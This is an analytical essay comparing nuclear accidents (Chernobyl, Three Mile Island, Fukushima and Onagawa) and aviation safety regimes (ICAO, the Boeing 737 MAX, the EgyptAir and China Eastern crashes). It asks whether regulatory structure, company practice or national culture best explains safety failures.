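Physicists had measured the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl unit that later exploded. Scientists at the Kurchatov Institute, which oversaw the design, warned in December that the effect was extremely dangerous. A few weeks later, the chief designer wrote to the RBMK plants that he intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. He never imposed the limit, and nobody changed the rods.

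The operators understood the 15-rod minimum as a rule for spreading power evenly across a large core. Nobody had explained to them that the shutdown system could increase the reactor's power if they went below that minimum. They also could not easily monitor the number, because a computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

The Soviet commission's report suggests several reasons for the silence. The designers had not calculated how severe the effect could be, and many engineers believed the conditions for it would never arise. Explaining the effect would also have been awkward, because Soviet rules required equipment to protect the reactor automatically and the designers had quietly passed part of that job to people. Secrecy added to the problem, as officials blamed a 1975 accident at an RBMK near Leningrad on a manufacturing defect, and Chernobyl's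 operators never learned that the design had contributed to it.

The political cause was that nobody outside the industry could insist on a repair. Until 1984 the nuclear safety inspectorate belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. It approved plans that broke several of the country's safety regulations, and it did not list the violations. The designers had built the shutdown system to avoid suddenly cutting the supply of electricity to the grid. The IAEA group concluded that the regulators were too weak to resist pressure for production.

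### How the blame moved

Soviet leaders heard about the design flaws within ten weeks of the accident. On 3 July 1986 Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, told the Politburo that the operators' mistakes were the main cause but that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous". He described the rod flaw and recommended building no new plants of the type. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) includes an English translation of the minutes.

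The Soviet delegation gave foreign experts in Vienna a different account that August, attributing the accident to an extremely improbable series of violations by the staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* noted at the time that the delegation's report proposed technical fixes and so implied that the design had weaknesses. But the delegation did not mention the rod effect, which Soviet experts first acknowledged abroad in 1987. The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet explanation plausible and based their first report on it. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals endorsed the emphasis on human error while stressing how much their own reactors differed from the RBMK.

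By 1992 the advisers had withdrawn or changed most of the specific charges.

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| They switched off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Procedures required this at low power, and that shutdown might have destroyed the reactor anyway |
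| They ran all eight cooling pumps | No rule forbade it, though some flow rates exceeded the limits |
| They left too few rods in the core | True, and more dangerous than the advisers had understood |

The advisers still faulted the operators, calling their critical actions "most ill judged". When the reactor did not reach the planned power, the staff changed the test on the spot instead of stopping. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test and served three years of a ten-year prison sentence, disputed even the revised account in Nuclear Engineering International. He rejected its suggestion that fast-flowing water had entered the core almost at boiling point and made the reactor unstable.

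The term "safety culture" comes from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group's 1986 report, which relied on the Soviet account of the accident. In 1992 the group applied the term to designers, ministries and regulators as much as to the control room. That was fairer to the operators, but it made the idea harder to test, because almost any failure anywhere in the country could now count as evidence of a bad culture. Soviet psychologists had studied the Chernobyl staff and found them no better or worse than the staff of other plants, so the problem was probably not peculiar to the people in that control room.

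Specialists still have trouble defining safety culture. According to the IAEA's *Human and Organizational Aspects of Assuring Nuclear Safety*, participants at a 2016 conference marking the concept's 30th anniversary collectively concluded that the industry had not clearly defined and properly applied it. They also doubted whether an idea developed largely in English-speaking countries would carry over easily to others.

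Engineers probably deserve credit for much of the later improvement. Soviet officials announced the main technical remedies less than a month and a half after the accident, which suggests that they had long known what to do. Plants added neutron absorbers, redesigned the control rods and installed a shutdown system that works in 2.5 seconds. RBMK reactors kept running in Russia, Ukraine and Lithuania through the Soviet collapse without another accident on the scale of Chernobyl. But operating rules and regulators changed in the same years, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the hardware.

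### An American accident with a similar history

This kind of failure does not require secrecy and one-party rule, because it also happened in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

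A commission appointed by President Jimmy Carter and led by the mathematician John Kemeny learned that a valve had stuck open in much the same way at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. Operators there had also reduced the flow of cooling water before they realised what was wrong. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors had urged his colleagues to send customers clearer instructions, but they had not done so by the time of the accident.

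The Kemeny Commission found that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. It blamed those mistakes largely on poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It also criticised the NRC, an independent agency, for sometimes putting the industry's convenience before safety. Above all, it wanted attitudes to change, because the belief that plants were safe enough had grown into a conviction after years without a serious accident.

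A known warning therefore did not reach the people who needed it, despite an open society and a legally independent regulator. The accidents differed most in their physical damage. A thick containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and the commission expected any effect on public health to be too small to detect. Chernobyl's reactor had nothing comparable around its core, although the Soviet commission declined to say how much such a building would have helped.

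Openness seems to have mattered more afterwards. The Kemeny Commission published its criticisms within seven months, and American plants changed their training and control rooms. The IAEA report's foreword says that the Soviet Union did not act on the lessons of Three Mile Island, including the need to train operators better and study earlier incidents systematically.

### Fukushima and the captured regulator

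On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically and the diesel generators started. A tsunami more than 14 metres high then came over a seawall designed for waves of about 6 metres (Banks, *The Fukushima accident*, 2012) and stopped the generators. Without power for cooling, the three reactors melted down. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) compares the four main Japanese inquiries. Three attributed the critical damage to the tsunami, while the fourth, by parliament's commission, concluded that the earthquake might already have damaged one reactor.

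Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, called the wave unforeseeable, but in 2006 its own engineers had simulated a larger tsunami than the plant was prepared for. Senior managers dismissed the result as academic. In 2008 another internal calculation produced a wave of 15.7 metres. Managers sent the method to outside experts for further study and built no new defences. TEPCO also admitted falsifying reports to its regulator in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014).

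The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, could have overruled TEPCO, but it belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and it depended on the industry for technical expertise. Retired officials took jobs at the companies they had supervised. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) adds that Japanese law did not require old plants to meet new safety standards. The agency also accepted TEPCO's decision to postpone its final report on earthquake safety from June 2009 to January 2016.

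Utilities had a practical reason to resist improvements. Admitting that an old reactor needed stronger defences would alarm nearby towns and help opponents who were suing to close the plant. Kingston (2012), in *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*, counts 14 lawsuits that accused the industry of hiding or playing down earthquake dangers, and the utilities won all of them. In one case, an expert witness for the industry was Haruki Madarame, who became chairman of the government's Nuclear Safety Commission three years later. When a lawyer asked him what would happen if every backup generator failed, he replied that "if we took all these possibilities into account, we could never build anything."

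The most detailed evidence of collusion comes from a commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, and led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine. Its ten members could use parliament's powers to obtain documents. They interviewed 1,167 people over about 900 hours and surveyed more than 10,000 evacuees and 2,400 plant workers. The commission concluded that the accident was man-made, and that utilities had captured the regulators by lobbying them and knowing far more than the regulators did.

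### The "Made in Japan" dispute

In his preface to the English edition, Kurokawa went further and traced the accident's fundamental causes to "the ingrained conventions of Japanese culture", including obedience, reluctance to question authority, groupism and insularity. He added that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have produced the same result.

The Fukushima commission's interviews and company records can show that regulators let TEPCO postpone a safety study, but not that they did so because they were Japanese. To show that, the commission would have had to compare them with regulators elsewhere who faced the same pressures, but nearly all its witnesses were Japanese.

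The Japanese version of the preface leaves out the phrase "Made in Japan", as Ikeda points out in *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident "Made in Japan"?*. It instead describes politicians, officials and businessmen uniting around national goals during the decades of fast growth, and mentions lifetime employment, promotion by seniority and nearly 50 years of one-party rule. It still refers to culture, saying that the Japanese public took these arrangements for granted and that national self-confidence turned into conceit. But it presents these attitudes as the product of a particular period and its institutions, which people can reform.

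Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University who specialises in Japan, criticised the English preface in the Financial Times in July 2012. He argued that blaming culture lets everyone escape responsibility, since nobody chose the culture. He added that a group of obedient Japanese was unlikely to have written a report so critical of authority. He thought individuals' choices had mattered, and he compared the closed world of Japan's nuclear industry to American finance before the 2008 crash.

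Ikeda similarly objects that if Japanese character caused the accident, plant operators in other countries would have nothing to learn from it, yet American utilities also lobby and sue their regulator. Ikeda is not a neutral critic, since he also argues that Japan's radiation rules are far too strict. He blames that strictness on a Japanese habit of deferring to public opinion, and concludes that the commission's report was also "Made in Japan". Since national character is supposed to explain both why Japan regulated reactors too loosely and why it regulates radiation too tightly, it does not explain much.

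Kurokawa and Ninomiya offer a reasonable reply in their 2018 article. They argue that Japan replaced its regulator without changing the habits that had made the old one weak, so new laws brought mostly cosmetic change. They want institutions to treat dissent as an obligation. Habits of deference could well make a bad regulator worse, but that is a much smaller claim than saying they caused the Fukushima accident.

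### Onagawa, another Japanese plant

The 2011 tsunami is a direct test of the idea that other Japanese people would have done the same. It struck four nuclear plants on the same coast, owned by three companies and overseen by one national regulator. Heights in the table are approximate and in metres above sea level.

| Plant | Operator | Height of site or wall | Height of tsunami | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
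| Fukushima Daiichi | TEPCO | 10 (site) | over 14 | Three meltdowns |
| Fukushima Daini | TEPCO | 12 (site) | 9 | Three of four reactors lost cooling; staff restored it within days |
| Onagawa | Tohoku Electric | 13.8 (site) | 13 | Safe shutdown of all three reactors |
| Tokai Daini | Japan Atomic Power | 6.1 (wall) | 5.4 | One of three generators failed; safe shutdown |

The Onagawa nuclear plant was about 60 kilometres nearer the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi. When Tohoku Electric planned Onagawa around 1970, its engineers expected a tsunami of about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, knew that a huge tsunami had struck the region in 869 and pressed for a much higher site. The company chose a height of 14.8 metres, and the 2011 earthquake lowered the ground by about one metre. At Fukushima, TEPCO had cut a bluff of about 35 metres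 down to 10, partly to build on firmer rock and partly to make seawater easier to pump up.

Airi Ryu and Najmedin Meshkati of the University of Southern California argued in 2014 that Onagawa survived because Tohoku Electric had a stronger safety culture. The comparison refutes the strongest version of the "Made in Japan" claim, since Hirai was Japanese and his company listened when he questioned the prevailing estimate. The comparison is weaker evidence that Tohoku Electric had a better culture in general. The decisive choice was four decades old, and a wave one metre higher would have flooded the site and perhaps made the same company look careless.

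The sites also differed in ways that had nothing to do with management. Onagawa stands on a coast where tsunamis killed some 22,000 people in 1896 and 3,000 in 1933, so its planners had strong reason to build high. Fukushima's coast had no comparable recent history. One of Onagawa's five outside power lines also kept working. According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, the Diet commission considered it a "lucky coincidence" that Onagawa and Tokai Daini escaped major accidents.

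The difference between good and bad companies doesn't fully explain what happened at the other two plants. TEPCO also ran Fukushima Daini, where the wave was lower, one outside power line survived and staff prevented a meltdown. At Tokai Daini, the plant's operator had acted in time on a new tsunami estimate from an outside authority, the local prefecture. After the prefecture published the estimate in 2007, the operator raised its wall from 4.9 metres to 6.1. The old wall would have been too low.

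### Inspection by rivals

The nuclear industry itself has responded to weak companies by having companies inspect one another. After Three Mile Island, American utilities realised that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies. The teams spend about two weeks at a plant watching people work, then grade the plant. INPO doesn't make the grades public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers'.

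Reactor owners face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The utilities' mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account, and federal law makes every reactor owner contribute if damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the system, also stresses the importance of the NRC in the background. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left.

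Unplanned shutdowns at American plants fell steeply during the 1980s, and INPO deserves some of the credit. But the NRC also tightened its rules and plants improved their equipment in the same period, so nobody can say how much. The Peach Bottom case suggests that peer inspection works best when a regulator can close a plant that ignores the inspectors, which matters to anyone who wants AI companies to copy the model.

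After Chernobyl, nuclear operators from many countries founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), at a meeting in Moscow in 1989. WANO had less power over its members than INPO did, because they shared no insurer or regulator. Peer review could also miss the most important danger. *Lessons From Fukushima* reports that a review of TEPCO's safety culture in 2010, a year before the Fukushima plant flooded, found that the company had sufficiently addressed earlier criticisms. WANO has since made its reviews more frequent and more demanding.

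Governments made a similar compromise in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which they adopted in 1994. Its members promise to put safety first and to keep regulators separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years they report on their progress and question one another. The treaty leaves each state responsible for the reactors on its territory and provides no international inspectors or penalties. Governments did not want foreigners to decide whether they could keep their power stations open, and countries with old Soviet reactors could not have met strict common standards quickly.

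This arrangement relies on states to describe themselves honestly. According to the National Research Council, Japan assured other members in its 2004 report under the treaty that its nuclear regulator was substantially separate from the promoters of nuclear power. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required stronger protection against large releases of radiation at existing plants as well as new ones. Several governments, including those of the United States and Russia, opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

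### National character, regulation or company practice

Regulatory structure fits the evidence best. Someone inside the industry had identified the danger about 18 months before Three Mile Island, more than two years before Chernobyl and at least three years before Fukushima. In each case, nobody outside the industry both understood the warning and compelled a company or ministry to act on it. Soviet, American and Japanese cultures have little in common, so national character could account for the same failure only with a different explanation for each country.

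Japan's later experience also points towards regulation as the explanation. The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the old agencies in 2012, and the law now requires old plants to meet new standards. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it. This was the first such refusal under the new rules, and national character had not changed much in those 12 years. But the shock of the accident probably made regulators bolder too, so the new structure doesn't explain the whole change.

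A regulator needs more than legal independence, as the NRC's failings before Three Mile Island show. It also needs the knowledge to recognise a warning and the willingness to make companies act on it despite the expense. Where the regulator lacks these, safety depends on company practice, which is why Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi could prepare so differently under the same national rules.

The case for weak regulation as the cause rests on a few accidents that investigators studied because they were disasters. Many plants with weak regulators have never had a serious accident, and Fukushima Daiichi ran for 40 years before a tsunami large enough to disable it struck. A weak regulator leaves known dangers in place, but a physical event still has to trigger an accident, and strong containment can keep that accident from becoming as severe as Chernobyl.

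## How did flying become safe under such different political systems?

An airliner can land in three countries in a day, unlike a nuclear power station, which stays in the country that licensed it, so governments have a direct interest in how well others regulate aviation. They can also refuse to let a foreign aircraft land. Over the past half-century, flying has become much safer under democracies, monarchies and one-party states. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put the worldwide risk of death at one in 13.7 million per passenger boarding in 2018–2022. They found that the risk had roughly halved every ten years. MIT News reports that passengers are about 39 times safer than they were in 1968–1977.

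### Common rules without a world regulator

The system rests on the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, which 52 governments signed. The Soviet Union boycotted the conference and joined only in 1970, and the People's Republic of China took up its seat a few years later. The treaty now has 193 members.

Each state keeps complete control of its own airspace, and an airline needs a country's permission to run a scheduled international service there. The state that registers an aircraft certifies it as fit to fly. Other states must accept that certificate only if the rules behind it meet the minimum standards written by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency.

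A government that finds a standard impractical may depart from it, but Article 38 of the convention requires it to notify ICAO of the difference immediately so that other countries know what to expect. Many governments neglect this duty. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a working paper from 2013, called the state of these notifications "far from satisfactory". Most of the governments that failed to notify had no working procedure for spotting differences, and 52% of those audited had no formal training programme for the staff involved. These findings suggest that weak administration causes more of the failures than political defiance does.

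ICAO cannot fine a government or ground an airline, so the pressure to comply comes mainly from other states. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing foreign regulators whose airlines fly to the United States. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines can keep their existing US routes but not add new ones, and US airlines may not sell seats on their flights. The FAA has downgraded large countries, including South Korea in 2001, India in 2014 and Mexico in 2021.

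ICAO made its audits of national regulators compulsory in 1999. When its auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's regulator in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The European Union has published a blacklist since 2006 and can ban every airline that a country oversees. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, after several crashes, and kept some on the list until 2018.

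Reputation matters too, even to a country as powerful as China. In a note on the draft, its Ministry of Transport said it was revising the country's accident investigation rules to match ICAO's, to prepare for an ICAO audit in 2022 and to protect China's image as a "responsible great power".

Foreign pressure works best on countries whose airlines want to fly abroad and whose governments can afford inspectors. The European Union has banned nearly all of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's airlines for almost two decades, but they still don't meet its safety standard. African airlines have also complained that the blacklist drives their passengers to European competitors. A ban can therefore be justified on safety grounds and still serve a commercial interest.

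### Learning from crashes and near misses

Under ICAO's rules, in Annex 13 to the convention, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. Blame is a matter for the courts. Investigators do not apportion it, because a mechanic who expects a prison sentence has good reason to hide a mistake that other mechanics may be making. Annex 13 also lets the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft take part in the investigation, so the country where it crashed does not control all the evidence.

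Investigators can also learn from incidents in which nobody dies. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge six weeks earlier after the same misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. As with Three Mile Island, one company's experience had not reached another.

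The FAA responded with a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over the scheme in 1976, and its staff remove names from the reports before sharing them. The FAA agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, and it waives penalties for most unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

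Safety specialists call this approach a "just culture". The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes how the FAA tries to measure the same openness among its own staff. After a survey of its safety office in late 2023, officials concluded that employees felt they could speak up without fear of retribution. But only 37% of the staff had responded, and people who fear retribution may be the least likely to answer.

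Reports also prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, found records of helicopters and airliners coming too close near the airport 15,214 times since October 2021, including 85 times when they were extremely close. The FAA had the data but had left the helicopter route in place.

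### How much safety still depends on the country

Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety records. In 2018–2022, passengers in the riskiest group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest. Grouping countries by safety record accounts for some of this gap, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

Countries with different types of government fall into the same risk groups. The safest group includes the United States, the European Union and Japan, but also China. The middle group includes democracies such as India, Brazil and South Korea as well as monarchies such as Qatar and Kuwait. Most of the world's poorest countries are in the riskiest group, although their risk also fell by about half in 2018–2022.

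The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights in 2025, with 394 deaths on board (IATA, 2026). Its averages for 2021–2025 show how rates vary with the region where the airline is registered. The last column gives the share of accidents in 2019–2023 for which the responsible governments completed a report as the Chicago Convention requires.

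| Region | Jet accidents per million flights | Turboprop accidents per million flights | All accidents per million flights | Reports completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5.37 | 14.40 | 9.37 | 19% |
| Former Soviet states (CIS) | 0.77 | 24.05 | 2.26 | 81% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 1.25 | 7.31 | 2.02 | 60% |
| North America | 1.21 | 3.36 | 1.33 | 78% |
| Europe | 1.16 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 75% |
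| Middle East and North Africa | 0.85 | 5.95 | 1.01 | 67% |
| Asia-Pacific | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 68% |
| North Asia (mostly China) | 0.14 | 3.65 | 0.18 | 67% |
| World | 0.98 | 3.70 | 1.27 | 63% |

North Asia's accident rate is about one-seventh of North America's. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the averages imply about 5 accidents in North Asia over five years and 60 in North America. Reporting may explain part of it, because most of these accidents killed nobody, IATA counts such accidents only if the damage was expensive enough, and a scraped tail is easier to hide than a crash. But Barnett and Reig Torra, who count deaths, also place China in the safest group.

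China had one of the world's worst air safety records in the early 1990s. Its regulator then wrote new rules modeled on American ones, with advice from the FAA and Boeing, and airlines replaced their Soviet aircraft with Western ones. Between August 2010 and March 2022, Chinese airlines had no fatal crashes. China remained a one-party state throughout, so a country can have a safe airline industry without elections or a free press. But because the reforms and the new aircraft arrived together, it is impossible to tell from China's record alone which mattered more.

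### Separating the machines from the institutions

Engineering clearly made flying much safer. Jet engines fail far less often than the large piston engines they replaced. Ground-proximity systems warn pilots who are about to fly into a hillside, and collision-avoidance systems direct one of two converging crews to climb and the other to descend. The sociologist John Downer stresses that manufacturers also change airliners gradually, so regulators can check a new model's expected reliability against long experience with similar ones. Barnett credits collision-avoidance systems for some of the improvement, along with training and the work of regulators and investigators.

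African airlines make about 44% of their flights in turboprops, against 11% worldwide, and turboprops have accidents more often. If African airlines had the world's mix of aircraft but kept their own accident rate for each type, their overall rate would fall from 9.4 accidents per million flights to about 6.3, which is still five times the world average. By this rough estimate, the mix of aircraft accounts for a little over a third of the gap between Africa and the world average.

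The remainder reflects more than institutions. African jets may be older, and some of the airports they use have short runways, poor lighting or no radar. Better institutions would fix some of this, and so would more money. IATA also reports that airlines that passed its safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the others. Well-run airlines are more likely to seek the audit, so the difference does not show how much the audit itself helps.

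Individual accidents show more directly how rules affect whether planes carry a safety device. In January 1992 an Airbus flown by the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The plane had no ground-proximity warning system. The United States had required these systems on large airliners since the mid-1970s, but France did not yet require them on domestic flights, and Air Inter thought they gave too many false alarms.

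In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, even though their collision-avoidance systems had worked as designed. The Russian crew's system told them to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed him. The cargo crew also descended, following their own system, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. International rules had not made clear which instruction took priority. ICAO later specified that pilots must follow the device, a rule that cost almost nothing and would have made the equipment effective.

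### The Boeing 737 MAX

Common standards let countries rely on one another's certificates, which saves work but also spreads mistakes. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and other regulators largely accepted its judgement. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing had designed the MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward on the wing and changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the angle was too steep. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On both flights a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

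Commercial pressure affected what pilots knew about the software. Airlines wanted a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the training was needed. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Its engineers also made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA specialists did not learn of the change.

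Part of the reason was that the FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees whom the manufacturers pay. It has long done this, and the practice is hard to avoid because manufacturers have most of the specialists. In October 2019 a review panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to judge it. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing the FAA's work. The problem was milder than the capture of Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima, but the FAA also depended on the industry it regulated for its knowledge.

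After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its roughly 45-year lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

China was the first country to ground the MAX, on 11 March 2019, less than a day after the Ethiopian crash. Indonesia followed within hours, and Britain, Australia, Singapore and the European Union the next day. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA's acting head said the agency had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada grounded it on 13 March, citing satellite data showing similarities between the two flights, and the United States followed the same day.

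Regulators had little data in those first days, but the two crashes were informative. According to IATA, airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016. If the MAX had made about 600,000 flights by then and was as safe as other airliners, the chance of two or more fatal crashes was about 1.3%. Someone who looked through enough aircraft types might find a coincidence that unlikely, but the FAA already knew that the MAX had a dangerous fault.

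The countries also differed over the burden of proof. The FAA wanted evidence linking the crashes before it acted, while China wanted evidence that the aircraft was safe before it flew again. National interest could explain both choices. Boeing was a leading American exporter, and China was in a trade war with the United States and developing a rival airliner. But Chinese airlines had more MAXs than any other country's and bore the cost of grounding them. China's motives therefore remain uncertain, and Britain and the European Union reached the same decision a day later.

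The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020. The new software compares both sensors and can no longer overpower the pilots, who now receive simulator training. European regulators did their own review and cleared it two months later. Chinese airlines resumed flying it only in January 2023, which may reflect caution, the pandemic, poor relations with Washington or all three.

### When a finding embarrasses a country

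On 31 October 1999 an EgyptAir Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt had the right to lead the investigation because the plane came down in international waters, but it handed the task to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The two countries reached opposite conclusions.

The NTSB concluded in 2002 that the relief first officer caused the dive by moving the controls. He was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected and the nose went down, and he calmly repeated "I rely on God" as the plane fell. The captain rushed back and tried to pull up, but the two halves of the elevator, the control surface on the tail, moved in opposite directions, which could happen if the two pilots were working against each other. Someone also shut off the engines. The NTSB did not call this suicide and said it had not determined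 why the first officer acted as he did.

Egyptian investigators rejected this conclusion and argued that a mechanical failure in the elevator was the likely cause, citing damaged rivets in the wreckage. Both sides had interests to protect, since the Egyptian state owned EgyptAir and an American company had built the aircraft. The physical evidence is a better guide to the cause than either side's motives. The NTSB tested the elevator failures that Egypt proposed and found that none matched the flight data and that pilots could have recovered from them.

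China has published no conclusion about China Eastern flight MU5735, which crashed in Guangxi in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. The Civil Aviation Administration of China refused a request for its progress report on the investigation because releasing it "may endanger national security and social stability", according to an official reply translated in Flightradar24's *China Eastern Airlines flight 5735 crashes en route to Guangzhou*. Many news reports have attributed the lack of a published conclusion to national security, but the reply does not mention a final report.

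Final accident reports are often late. Shao Quan, an aviation specialist in Nanjing, told Kankanews that only 25% of the roughly 1,000 commercial accidents worldwide over 30 years had a final report within a year. ICAO's rules therefore require a government that misses the 12-month target to publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. China's rules on investigating aircraft accidents, the Ministry of Transport's *民用航空器事件技术调查规定* (2020, amended 2022), impose the same duty. They let officials withhold a final report where the law bars publication, but the sentence requiring anniversary updates contains no such exception.

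China published updates in the first two years and then stopped. In early May 2026 the NTSB, which had read the flight data recorder because Boeing built the plane, released the data in response to a freedom of information request. AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off* reports that the switches that supply fuel to both engines moved to "cutoff" at the same moment while the plane was cruising. A pilot must lift each switch before moving it, so they are unlikely to have been moved by accident. Neil Campbell, a former Australian investigator, said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times that the actions looked like a "deliberate event". The data do not show who moved the switches or why.

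The international system limited what China could conceal, because foreign investigators held a copy of the data and American law let them release it after two years, but it could not make China explain the crash. The NTSB found no safety problem with the aircraft, so China's silence probably did not leave planes flying with a mechanical fault. But if a pilot crashed the plane deliberately, the missing lessons may concern pilots' mental health. After a Germanwings co-pilot crashed an Airbus in the French Alps in 2015, French investigators published a full report within a year, with recommendations on medical checks, confidentiality and support for ill pilots.

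### Did deference in the cockpit cause crashes?

Korean Air lost aircraft at a rate of 4.79 per million departures between 1988 and 1998, about 17 times the rate of United Airlines. In "The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes," a chapter of his bestseller *Outliers*, Gladwell (2008) attributed much of this to Korean culture, arguing that junior pilots deferred to captains and only hinted at danger. His main example was a Korean Air jet that hit a hill while approaching Guam in 1997, killing 228 people.

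The NTSB found that the first officer and flight engineer on the Guam flight had failed to challenge the captain properly. But it also cited the captain's tiredness and Korean Air's poor training, and faulted the FAA for disabling much of a ground-based system that could have warned controllers that the plane was too low.

Gladwell's account of the training is inconsistent. In an interview that Salon (2008) quotes, he denied that badly trained pilots were to blame and pointed to a "cultural legacy". Yet in his own chapter he describes an internal audit at Korean Air that raised doubts about whether some first officers could land a Boeing 747 if the captain collapsed. Greenspun (2009), a pilot, offers a simpler explanation in *Foreign Airline Safety versus U.S. Major Airlines*, arguing that many foreign airlines hire first officers with little experience, whereas those at major American airlines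 have usually flown for years. A novice of any nationality may keep quiet because he knows less than the captain.

Crews from less hierarchical countries have kept quiet too. At Tenerife in 1977, a Dutch captain began his take-off while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the runway was clear but did not persist, and the collision killed 583 people. The following year, a United crew in Oregon ran out of fuel while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem and his colleagues failed to make him understand the danger. US airlines responded by teaching junior crew to speak up and captains to listen, a method now called crew resource management.

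In *Culture and Plane Crashes* (2017), Enomoto and Geisler tested the claim using data from 68 countries for 1970–2012. They measured deference with "power distance", a score for how readily people accept unequal authority, which the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede derived from surveys. After controlling for the number of flights, income per person and winter weather, they found that 10 extra points of power distance were associated with about five more accidents over the 43 years. The association was statistically significant but small. A one-standard-deviation increase in power distance was associated with a 0.06-standard-deviation increase in accidents, compared with 0.98 for the number of flights.

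The study is too weak to support even that modest effect. Enomoto and Geisler predicted the number of accidents instead of the rate, so their equation adds the same five accidents to Malta, with 381,000 flights, as to the United States, with 298 million. It predicts nearly 60 accidents for South Korea, which had 15. South Korea's rate was 2.6 accidents per million flights, below the American rate of 4.5. These rates don't rule out an effect of Korean culture, because the accident counts include corporate jets and military transports while the flight counts cover only airlines.

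Income per person is also a poor control for the quality of airports and maintenance. In the countries with data, its correlation was only 0.14 with airport investment and 0.05 with maintenance spending. Eleven Arab countries share one set of culture scores because Hofstede did not score them separately. Their accident rates range from fewer than 3 per million flights in Qatar and Tunisia to 135 in Sudan, and their shared power distance score cannot explain any of that difference.

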